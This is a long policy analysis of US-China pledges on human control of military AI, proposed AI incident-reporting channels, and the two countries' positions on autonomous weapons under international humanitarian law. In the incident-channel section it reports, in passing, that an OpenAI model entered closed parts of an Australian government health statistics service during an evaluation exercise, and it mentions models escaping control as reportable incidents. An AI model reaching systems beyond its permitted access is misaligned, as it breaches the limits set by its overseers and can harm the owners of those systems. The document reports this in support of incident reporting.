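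The two governments' different names for the technology probably do not explain the gap. When a reporter asked about the American switch to "super intelligence" (SI) after the September summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China respected the American term and that all sides could keep discussing the matter, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The name would matter if either military later argued that SI means only the most advanced models, because much of the software that now picks out targets would then fall outside the pledge.

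No joint text of the understanding is public, and as of early December Beijing had neither confirmed nor denied the military part. Bessent used the phrase "when it says that both sides agree", which might refer to a document but could also describe an unwritten understanding. On the same day in Shenzhen, the two governments and Russia published an agreed declaration on other subjects, so they were able to produce a joint text when they wanted one.

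Xi may have agreed to the military point in conversation, before officials had settled any wording. China may have agreed but preferred not to announce it. Or Bessent may have heard Xi's general line about human control and applied it to weapons himself. Some kind of spoken assent seems likely, because Bessent made the claim prominently and Beijing did not dispute it. But his two versions differ too much for either to be treated as the agreed wording. Lima is a much firmer case, because the two governments published the same commitment there.

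Trump's other remarks in Shenzhen are another reason for caution. He warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A president who dislikes global regulation can still accept a limit on weapons, but he is less likely to want that limit interpreted broadly.

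### Three cases

Readers can test the wordings on an automatic interceptor that shoots down incoming missiles, a drone swarm that picks its own targets after a person launches it, and a target list that a machine draws up and an officer approves in seconds.

| Wording | Automatic interceptor | Drone swarm | Machine-made target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" | Forbidden if each shot counts as a decision | Forbidden if each choice of target counts as a decision | Allowed |
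| AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed | Forbidden if the attack is major | Allowed |
| "No major military operation" launched without a human | Allowed | Allowed, since a person launched it | Allowed |
| AI "under human control" (Xi) | Probably allowed if the crew can switch it off | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lima) | Not covered | Not covered unless nuclear | Not covered unless nuclear |

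Warships have carried automatic interceptors for decades. An American crew can switch its ship's Phalanx gun to automatic, which lets it find, track and fire at missiles without an order for each shot, because a missile skimming the sea may leave only seconds to react. Chinese warships carry similar guns. If "any military decisions" includes each shot, both navies would have to give up this protection, which neither would agree to do. The broad version of the pledge therefore only works if switching the gun on and watching it counts as being "involved". But a commander could then use the same definition to justify a drone swarm that chooses its own targets under human watch.

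Interceptors can also kill people by mistake. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after their computers misidentified the planes as missiles. If the same thing happened to a Chinese aircraft near Taiwan, the United States and China could be close to a major operation even though neither had launched one.

The choice of words matters most for drone swarms. Suppose an officer sends 200 drones into an area with orders to destroy air defences, and each drone decides for itself what counts as an air defence. Under the narrow version, the officer's launch satisfies the agreement however many targets the drones then choose. Under "any military decisions", read strictly, someone would have to take part in each choice. Under the middle phrase, that AI not be "autonomous for major military actions", compliance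 depends on whether sending 200 drones is a major action. Bessent did not define "major", and the Chinese readout does not contain the word.

Xi's phrase is no easier to apply, because it doesn't specify whether a human must be able to step in throughout an attack or only at the start. An officer who can call drones back has some control over them, but loses it if the enemy jams the radio link while the drones are choosing targets.

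The machine-made list is the most troubling of the three cases because nearly any reading of the pledge would allow it. A human is involved, approves every target and starts the operation. But if the software proposes 300 targets, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each will finish in 100 minutes, while one who spends ten minutes on each will need 50 hours. In 20 seconds the officer can check that a target has a name and a location, but probably not whether the data behind it are out of date. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account of how it used the system.

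Pledges would be more useful if they specified what the human has to do. For instance, the two governments could agree that a person must see the evidence behind each target, have time to reject the target and be able to stop the attack. None of the published wordings specifies the human's duties, and neither does the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The accident that analysts worry about most starts small, with one drone boat firing on one patrol ship. The boat's decision to fire would be a "military decision" but hardly a "major military operation". A pledge that covers only major military operations would be the easiest for the two governments to keep, but it would leave out the most likely way for AI to start a fight between them.

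### Bessent's claim about competition

Bessent told CNBC that the rivalry over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. He also said the chip restrictions issued that week were proper.

He is probably right about the narrow version, because it requires neither side to give up anything it is competing for. Both armed forces can keep buying autonomous drones, building faster targeting software and training officers to use them, as long as a person gives the order to begin a major operation. The wording "no major military operation" does not hinder the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command.

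The rivalry would directly strain an understanding based on the broad version, which would require a human to take part in every decision. A force that complied would lose some of the speed and resistance to jamming that make autonomy attractive, and its commanders would worry that the other side was cheating. Bessent's confidence makes most sense if he thinks Trump and Xi agreed to the narrow version, which is the one he used in his remark about competition.

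### The three-power statement on nuclear war

Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first meeting of its kind. They issued a short four-point declaration. The first three points concern reform of the UN, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say that their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

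The Lima sentence would have been easy to add because China and the United States had already agreed to it. Russia is not known to have made the same promise to either country. There is no public sign that anyone proposed adding the sentence. Perhaps the officials drafting the text kept to old, familiar language, but Trump has therefore not endorsed the nuclear pledge on AI in any published joint text with Xi.

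Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the whole document as worthless, noting that the promised dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. The vow about nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The five nuclear powers on the Security Council repeated it on 3 January 2022, 52 days before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and Trump has ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing. The invasion did not break the 2022 vow, which was about nuclear war, but Russia's hints made the vow worth less.

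The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) is less scornful, though it too finds no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing risks. It notes, as Croucher does not, that Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's traditional condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control. This might be an opening, but it might also just be an omission, because Trump told Fox News the same morning that when he asks China to stop building weapons, China asks whether he will cut his own arsenal by 2,000. If Trump described those exchanges accurately, China still holds to its condition and has put a number on it.

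Trump was warmer in the meeting itself, where he said that the three nuclear powers had a special responsibility for peace and that all issues should be resolved through dialogue, according to Xinhua's *Trump stresses responsibility of U.S., China, Russia for world peace, stability* (2026). But American and Chinese officials have held no formal talks on nuclear arms control since 2023, though they met quietly on the sidelines of other gatherings in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. Washington broke off its nuclear dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. Now that three governments are involved, any one of them can halt the talks over a quarrel with either of the others.

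### Whether such pledges are empty

The Lima pledge alone gives strong grounds for scepticism. Neither president was planning to hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, so the promise required no change from either. They left the key word undefined, neither country can inspect the other's command system, and no talks on the subject are known to have taken place in the two years since. Shenzhen looks weaker still, because only one government has described the military promise and Udinmwen notes that neither has explained how it would work. Good publicity from such pledges may also make leaders feel less need to take harder steps.

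Promises that commit governments to little have still sometimes been followed by concrete agreements. Two years after their 1985 statement, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals and signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Croucher cites the centres to show how little the 2026 declaration offers by comparison, but the 1985 statement did not provide for any centres either. It is hard to know how much that statement contributed, since Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and was changing Soviet policy in many other areas.

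A better argument rests on how China makes decisions. If Wuthnow is right that Chinese officials want principles settled first, any working-level talks would have to start from a statement by Xi. Before November 2024, an American officer who asked the PLA about human control was raising an American topic. Since Lima, that officer could ask how the PLA carries out a principle its own commander-in-chief has affirmed, at least for nuclear weapons.

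Shenzhen is less useful to that officer. A PLA general who did not want to discuss drones could correctly say that Xi's published words do not mention them. Until Beijing confirms the military part, the Pentagon would have to quote the US Treasury secretary's account of what Xi said, which Chinese officers are unlikely to accept as an instruction.

The sceptics have the stronger case so far, mainly because nobody followed up on Lima. The change of president in Washington explains some of the delay but hardly all of it, since Trump and Xi have now met several times. The action plan that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to write could change that assessment. Xi said in Shenzhen that communication between the two countries' teams needed to keep up with the leaders, so he evidently expects officials to do some work. If the plan includes human control of weapons and assigns the subject to the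 two militaries, their officers could begin with cases that the current wordings leave open, such as whether launching a swarm counts as controlling it. The Miami meeting in mid-December gives China an early chance to include the military promise in its own readout.

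## Warning each other of AI incidents

A drone boat could ram a patrol ship without breaking most of the pledges on human control. The two governments could keep such an accident from escalating by quickly telling each other what had happened. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They have published no rules for it, and Bessent describes it as a way to warn about failures of advanced models, so it may not cover a drone boat collision.

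### From Beijing to Washington

Before Trump went to Beijing in May, there were quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication on AI like those it had in other areas.

The trip produced less than that. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would start a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The article does not quote him mentioning an emergency channel or armed forces. Expectations for the first round were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence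 talks in September*, thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier AI model.

That first round took place in New York on 20 September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles trade, met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the economic business first and gives AI one sentence at the end. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats from the two countries had already held a first AI dialogue outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024.

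At the White House on 24 September, Xi proposed further exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and joint efforts against its misuse. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and the two countries should keep talking about it, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). The White House published a fact sheet late the next day. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, highlights two commitments: a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI", which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

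CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They treated this as separate from the AI channel and have published nothing connecting the two. Either could plausibly cover an accident with an armed drone.

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He was talking about models in general, though the last phrase could apply to weapons.

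### Whether officials met in November

There is no public evidence that a separate AI meeting took place in November. Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng spoke by video on 6 November, but Xinhua's *何立峰与美财长、贸易代表视频通话* (2026) mentions only trade, including China's "serious concern" about recent American restrictions. By 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, neither government had announced a date for the AI exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

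Both lead officials then went to Shenzhen. 杨 and 王 list He among those at the presidents' meeting on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC about it after he got back. But the Chinese account doesn't mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue, and neither does Lawder and Chiacu's report on Bessent's interview. A Caixin commentary of 24 November by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

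The officials may have met quietly, or their meeting may have been postponed. More likely, the two governments counted the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, and if his account of the understanding on human involvement is right, the exchange did cover military matters. There is still no sign that anyone used the Shenzhen meeting to settle how the incident channel would work.

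### What a working channel needs

Such a channel needs at least five things before anyone can use it in an emergency, and very little about any of them is public.

| What it needs | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Bessent speaks of incidents involving a country's own "SI" models; Abiri speaks of "AI-related incidents" | An agreed definition, and whether weapons count |
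| Threshold for reporting | The incident must be "serious" | Any test of seriousness |
| Named office on each side | Bessent and He lead the talks | Who sends and receives messages, day or night |
| Time limit | Bessent wants notice to be swift | A number of hours |
| Review afterwards | Nothing | Who investigates, and what they share |

Whether the channel has any military use depends on the definition. Under Bessent's wording, the Pentagon could reasonably say that a boat's steering software is not an "SI model" and that a collision therefore falls outside the channel. The looser phrase "AI-related incidents" would cover the collision.

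A recent OpenAI incident in Australia shows how hard it is to set the threshold. EconoTimes reports that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of the company's models entered parts of a government health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington could have called the incident minor because it did no known damage, or serious because a model had gone where it should not. Beijing would very probably have called it an intrusion.

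The two countries could avoid having to agree first on what "super intelligence" means by defining the threshold by the effect on the other country. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster, takes roughly this approach. It requires a state to report when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. An equivalent rule for AI would require notice whenever a system acting outside its instructions had harmed, or might soon harm, the other country's people, ships, aircraft or networks.

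Some people on the Chinese side have thought about these details. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, lists matters to settle, including what counts as a major risk, which events each side must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. The article cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been very short in September and that the plan was to take up specific issues in November. Its examples are models that escape control, and it does not mention weapons. The article is not a statement of government policy, though Yuyuan Tantian is unlikely to have published a list that officials disliked.

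Even under a well-drafted rule, both governments would have reasons to keep quiet. A notice about a malfunctioning drone reveals that the drone was there and something about how it fails. A government could also abuse the channel by attacking on purpose and then reporting an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists contributor cited by EconoTimes, worries that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack because the two don't agree on what a notice means or how to respond.

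Practice would help the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow steps, including joint or parallel exercises based on AI scenarios. Officers who had rehearsed an invented accident would at least recognise the form used to report a real one.

### A standing dialogue with military subgroups

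Godek and Elmgren have proposed a body, the US-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, that could do most of this work. It would have four jobs: agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents, routinely sharing information about risks and domestic rules, setting up notification procedures, and consulting after an incident to review it. A coordinating group led by representatives of the two governments would oversee several subgroups, and the body would start up in phases.

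The subgroups would cover military and non-military matters and include technical officials, people from industry and cybersecurity specialists. Industry should be included because a company will often be the first to know that its model has malfunctioned. For incidents involving military AI "in the physical world", such as a drone collision, Godek and Elmgren would adapt the two defence ministries' existing channels: the maritime safety talks under the MMCA, the annual policy talks and the Defense Telephone Link between the ministries.

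It makes sense for the existing defence channels to handle collisions. Their officers already know the ships, the places and often each other, and the PLA would not have to take instructions from economic officials. However, China has stopped MMCA meetings in disputes over Taiwan, and it could do the same to a military subgroup built on the MMCA. Urgent notices should therefore not depend on meetings, so that the two sides can still report a new accident when a session is cancelled, even if the review of earlier ones is delayed.

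### The encounter rules of 2014

The US and Chinese navies already have rules for meeting at sea. In April 2014, at a symposium in Qingdao, 21 Pacific navies, including these two, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Under the code, captains should keep a safe distance, use standard radio phrases and signals, and avoid aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar at other ships.

In November that year the Pentagon and China's defence ministry added two memoranda. One covers advance notice of major military activities. The other sets rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships, which they extended to aircraft in September 2015. All of this is voluntary. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer passed within about 45 yards of the American destroyer Decatur near a disputed reef, although both navies had adopted the code four years earlier.

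None of these documents contains rules written for uncrewed craft, and much of the text assumes that someone is on board. The section on aircraft, for instance, asks aircrew to avoid uncivil language and unfriendly gestures. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea includes a crew under military discipline in its definition of a warship. Under the US Navy's legal handbook, the commander and crew can be elsewhere, so an uncrewed vessel could count as a warship. If China disagreed, it could argue that the code did not protect such a vessel.

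The practical gap is probably worse than the legal one. An uncrewed boat can follow the code as long as a remote operator answers the radio. If the boat loses its link to the operator, its software has to recognise a Chinese ship, keep the boat at a safe distance and reply to a hail. The code and the memorandum also do not cover coast guard ships, which do much of China's patrolling in disputed waters.

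China and the United States have had one serious quarrel over an uncrewed craft at sea. On 15 December 2016 a Chinese navy boat picked up an unarmed American underwater glider off the Philippines, while the crew of the survey ship that had launched it radioed for its return. The glider had not hit anyone. China's defence ministry said the sailors had wanted to make sure it did not endanger passing ships, and China returned it five days later.

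### A collision in the South China Sea

Suppose an uncrewed American patrol vessel is steering itself through the South China Sea at two in the morning. Its software mistakes a Chinese navy patrol ship for a fishing boat that will give way, and the vessel hits the ship's side. Two Chinese sailors go overboard. The impact also breaks the vessel's satellite link.

| Time since collision | Without a channel | With a working channel |
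|---|---|---|
| First minutes | The Chinese captain hails the vessel, gets no answer and reports a ramming. American operators see only that the link has dropped | The same |
| 1 hour | Chinese commanders have to guess whether more vessels are coming. An American destroyer sets off to find the missing one | An American duty officer sends a notice: which vessel, where it was, that nobody ordered an attack, and that similar vessels nearby are stopping |
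| 3 hours | Chinese warships and the destroyer converge, and each side sees the other's search as reinforcement | The two sides agree that China will search for the sailors and the destroyer will stay 20 kilometres away |
| 8 hours | Video of the damage spreads in China. The Pentagon says it is investigating | A second notice gives a likely cause |
| 24 hours | The Pentagon announces a malfunction. Beijing suspects an excuse | Both governments publish the same basic facts and argue about blame |
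| 30 days | China still has the wreck, and each side has its own story | Officers review the accident and discuss changes to prevent another |

The most important entry is the notice after one hour. A statement that the vessel malfunctioned would prove little by itself, but if the notice also promises to stop the other vessels, Chinese radar operators can watch whether they do. If the vessels stop, an attack looks much less likely. The notice therefore works best when it announces an action that the other side can check for itself, and the sender must be able to take that action within minutes.

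A channel would not settle every dispute. China would want to study the wreck, and a patrol vessel full of navigation and targeting software would be worth far more to it than a glider. American commanders might refuse to hold the destroyer back while Chinese sailors took the American vessel apart. Washington might also hesitate to name a likely cause after eight hours, since it could be wrong and the admission could cost it money. But these disputes over property and blame can wait longer than the question of whether an attack is under way.

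The second column also assumes that the channel accepts military incidents. Under the rules as of early December 2026, an American duty officer could not know which office to contact or whether the event was an AI incident.

### When nobody answers

China has often left such calls unanswered. After the Hainan collision in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials by phone. The two defence ministries agreed to set up the Defense Telephone Link in 2008, but officials normally arrange calls on it in advance, so it is poorly suited to urgent warnings. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the top White House official on Asia, complained that hotlines to China had rung for hours in empty rooms. After China's defence minister refused the call about the balloon in February 2023, his ministry said that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talking.

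There are exceptions. The PLA welcomed American reassurance in the autumn of 2020, when Beijing feared an attack. In September 2024 the US commander in the Pacific and the head of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea, held their first call. But that call was scheduled and took place on a calm day, so it is weak evidence of what would happen after a collision in the middle of the night.

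If nobody in Beijing answered in the example, the outcome would fall between the two columns. The United States could still stop its other vessels, keep the destroyer at a distance and broadcast what had happened on the open radio frequency that all ships monitor, where the Chinese captain would hear it. But the two sides could not agree on who should search where, and American commanders would have to keep holding back without knowing whether anyone had understood why.

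This is a good argument for sending written notices that require no reply. Berkowitz notes that some people have likened the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was a teleprinter line that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers they added later are staffed around the clock and exchange written messages in agreed formats. A written notice also suits the PLA's habits better than a call. Even if lower-ranking Chinese officers cannot speak for the government until their leaders have settled on a position, they can receive a message and pass it up.

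Sending a warning would be harder for China. If a Chinese drone hit an American ship, a PLA duty officer would have to report a Chinese failure to the Pentagon within an hour or so, perhaps before Xi had heard about it. The officer would need standing permission, which only the top leadership could give. China may also be leaving calls unanswered on purpose, to keep the other side worried. No message format can fix that, though the tactic makes less sense when Chinese sailors are in the water and the Americans know where the sailors' vessel was heading.

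### Treasury and trade officials in charge

Placing the talks under economic officials has advantages. As a vice premier, He Lifeng outranks the foreign ministry official who led the Chinese side in 2024, and he can get several ministries to cooperate. Unlike the participants in the Geneva dialogue, he and Bessent meet often and talk by video in between, so either can raise AI without asking for a special meeting.

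The drawback is that the AI talks now depend on the trade talks. China's commerce ministry says that follow-up work will continue under the trade mechanism, where Chinese officials also protest against American trade restrictions. Bessent kept chip controls out of his alert proposal, but he cannot stop He from thinking about them or raising them in the next trade round. If the tariff truce collapsed, the same few people would have to fight about tariffs while building trust about runaway models. They might manage it, as they did in November, when the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip rule.

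It is also not entirely clear which ministry in Beijing is in charge of AI talks with the United States. On 28 September, four days after the commerce ministry's statement, the foreign ministry's Guo said China was ready to keep talking through an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI and stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). He did not mention the trade mechanism. The two ministries may have been describing the same talks in their own terms. But if both expect to run them, an urgent American notice could go to the wrong ministry.

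The arrangement is poorly suited to military accidents because neither Treasury Secretary Bessent nor Vice Premier He could order a drone squadron to stop within the hour. A notice sent from the Pentagon through the Treasury and the vice premier's office to the Central Military Commission would probably arrive after warships had reached the scene.

The two governments could fix much of this without a new institution. Their planned memorandum on military crisis communication could say that the two militaries will report accidents with uncrewed or AI-guided craft directly to each other, and name the offices that will handle the reports. Bessent and He would then continue to handle the incidents better suited to them, such as a commercial model breaking into the computer systems of a hospital or a bank.

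## International law as common ground

A warning that a drone has malfunctioned helps in the first hours after an accident, but it doesn't address whether anyone should have sent the drone out, or under what limits. In wartime, international humanitarian law (IHL) sets those limits, and both governments say they accept it. Lawyers can also discuss what a rule means without revealing a real weapon or giving up a patrol, so China should find IHL easier to discuss than most subjects.

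American and Chinese diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in Geneva for about a decade. China calls for a ban and the United States resists one, but the gap is smaller in practice than it seems, mainly because of how China defines the weapons it would ban.

### China's five marks

In April 2018 China gave the CCW's expert group a paper with five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

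- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes in or controls any part of its task.
- **Impossible to stop:** once it has started, nobody can end the attack.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

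The 2018 paper used these characteristics to define all lethal autonomous weapons. In July 2022 China applied them only to a smaller group, "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it wanted states to prohibit. Other autonomous weapons would be "acceptable" if they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they can comply with IHL. China did not explain how to treat a weapon that fits neither description.

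In a third paper, submitted to a CCW conference at the end of 2021, China addresses military AI in general. It asks countries to keep weapons under human control and obey IHL, and asks major powers in particular not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. That last request was almost certainly aimed at Washington. The paper does not propose a ban or define an autonomous weapon.

Outsiders have often thought China's position stricter than it is. Fortune (2021), for example, listed China with Austria and New Zealand as favouring a ban. But those two countries want rules that would affect weapons armies are already buying, while China's five criteria describe something closer to a weapon that has escaped human control.

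### The American position

The United States argues that international humanitarian law (IHL) already governs autonomous weapons, and that states should work on applying it before they write a treaty. In papers from 2018 and 2019, it argues that IHL binds the people who use a weapon, not the weapon, so a commander who launches an autonomous drone must expect its attack to be lawful, just as with a missile. The papers also argue that autonomy can spare civilians, for instance when a munition that has missed its target disarms itself.

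Washington relies heavily on legal reviews, in which military lawyers check a new weapon before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to conduct these reviews. China joined the protocol in 1983 but has published very little about how it carries them out. The United States has never ratified the protocol but has published a good deal about its own reviews, which the Pentagon has conducted as a matter of policy since 1974.

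Although the United States opposes some prohibitions, in 2023 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully under international humanitarian law. Critics objected that such weapons were already illegal. That December the United States also voted for a UN General Assembly resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, while China abstained.

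| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What to prohibit | Weapons with the five marks | Weapons that cannot comply with IHL |
| Whether existing law is enough | No, it supports a new protocol | Yes, though states should clarify it |
| Developing autonomous weapons | Outside its proposed ban | Allowed, subject to review |
| Preferred phrase | Human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment |
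| Legal reviews | Treaty duty, few details public | National policy, published procedures |

### A munition that hunts radars

A loitering munition is a small drone that carries a warhead, circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. One of the oldest is the Harpy, which Israel designed in the 1980s to destroy air defence radars. Israel sold some to China in the 1990s. In 2004 it took parts of them back for what American officials believed was an upgrade, and the Pentagon objected. A Chinese company has since shown a very similar munition. The United States also worked on a radar-hunting missile, but cancelled it in 1991.

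Suppose a crew loads such a munition with the signals of three types of military radar, gives it a search area 40 kilometres square and launches it. The munition can circle for four hours, and it destroys itself if it finds no radar. It has no radio link, so nobody can call it back.

| China's mark | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes, the warhead could kill a radar's crew |
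| Autonomy | Arguable: nobody intervenes after launch, but people chose the area and the radar types |
| Impossible to stop | Arguable: nobody can recall it, but it ends its own flight after four hours |
| Indiscriminate effect | No, it ignores everything except the three signals |
| Evolution | No, its list of signals never changes |

This munition is not a lethal autonomous weapon under China's 2018 definition, but it is one under the Pentagon's, because it picks a radar and attacks it without further human input. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 for targets that a person has selected does not apply, because the crew chose types of radar rather than a particular radar. The Pentagon could still approve the munition after a review.

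China's later split between acceptable and unacceptable weapons gives an odder result, because the munition fits neither category. It lacks at least two of the characteristics that define an unacceptable weapon, but it can't count as acceptable because nobody can suspend it in flight. If China took the requirement of suspension "at any time" seriously, it would have to add a recall link to any radar-hunting munitions the PLA owns that lack one.

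A ban using China's definition could cover almost no weapons, because a weapon apparently needs all five characteristics to qualify. A manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. Few generals would want a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks regardless of the target, and international humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. If any one characteristic were enough, the ban would be too broad, since lethality alone would outlaw rifles. A workable ban would need some combination in between, such as covering autonomous weapons that are also either unstoppable or indiscriminate, but China has not proposed one.

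IHL is more useful because it applies to how people use the munition. The crew must first consider whether the three signals always come from military objects, since some military radars also guide civilian airliners. Then they must weigh the likely harm to civilians, which is difficult because the munition cannot detect a bus parked beside the radar and the crew must judge four hours in advance. As a precaution, they might cut the search area to ten kilometres square and the flight to one hour, so that their judgement has to cover only a sixteenth of the ground and a quarter of the time.

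The best reason to think IHL could be common ground is that an American and a Chinese lawyer could probably agree on most of this without settling whether the munition counts as an autonomous weapon.

### The principles of 2019

Both countries have already accepted some general rules. In November 2019 the CCW's members, which decide by consensus, endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. The most important are that IHL applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states should review new weapons in line with their legal obligations. Others concern the risk of hacking or theft by terrorists, and testing during design. Another is that states should not treat the weapons as if they were people.

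These principles left each government to decide what counts as an autonomous weapon and how much a human must do. China and the United States could each endorse them without changing any weapon or procedure, and neither is known to have changed one as a result.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States then tried to gather support for a longer list outside the UN. It launched the Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023 and revised it that November. Endorsing governments agree, among other things, to:

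- carry out legal reviews of military AI;
- have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, such as weapons;
- train the people who use AI to understand its limits;
- test systems throughout their service life;
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The declaration is not binding and applies to all military AI, including office software. The first version also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the revised one left this out.

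The State Department's last published count, in late 2024, was 58 endorsers, slightly more than the 55 that Camp and Bachman found. China has never endorsed the declaration and has given no detailed reason, but Beijing was always going to find it hard to sign a text that Washington had drafted and promoted among its partners, whatever it contained. The Trump administration is not known to have withdrawn from the declaration or to have done much to promote it.

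The REAIM summits on responsible military AI should have been easier for China because other countries ran them. The Netherlands hosted the first with South Korea as its partner.

| Summit | United States | China | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | China's envoy opposed seeking "hegemony" through AI and wanted the work done at the UN |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Attended but did not endorse | China gave no specific objection and called its own attitude open and constructive |
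| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Neither gave a detailed reason |

The Hague document was a short call to action, while the Seoul document was more detailed and covered nuclear weapons, which may be why China accepted the first and refused the second. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the result. Delegates blamed tension between the United States and Europe, and the Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want rules but fear that rivals will ignore them. The United States and China ended up with the same position on REAIM, but only because the United States stopped endorsing its documents.

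### The text of September 2026

The CCW made more progress. Its experts had been working since 2024 on a draft that their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a version from November 2024. But Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the group might well fail because states still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon and how to ensure human control.

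The United States was one of the obstacles. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 the American delegation would not accept the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella, who works for a disarmament group, plausibly links the refusal to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over AI in weapons, but American officials had preferred the word "judgment" for more than a decade before that quarrel.

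The group nevertheless reached agreement on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had joined the consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Both China and the United States joined. The outcome is a set of elements for a possible future instrument, so it is not legally binding.

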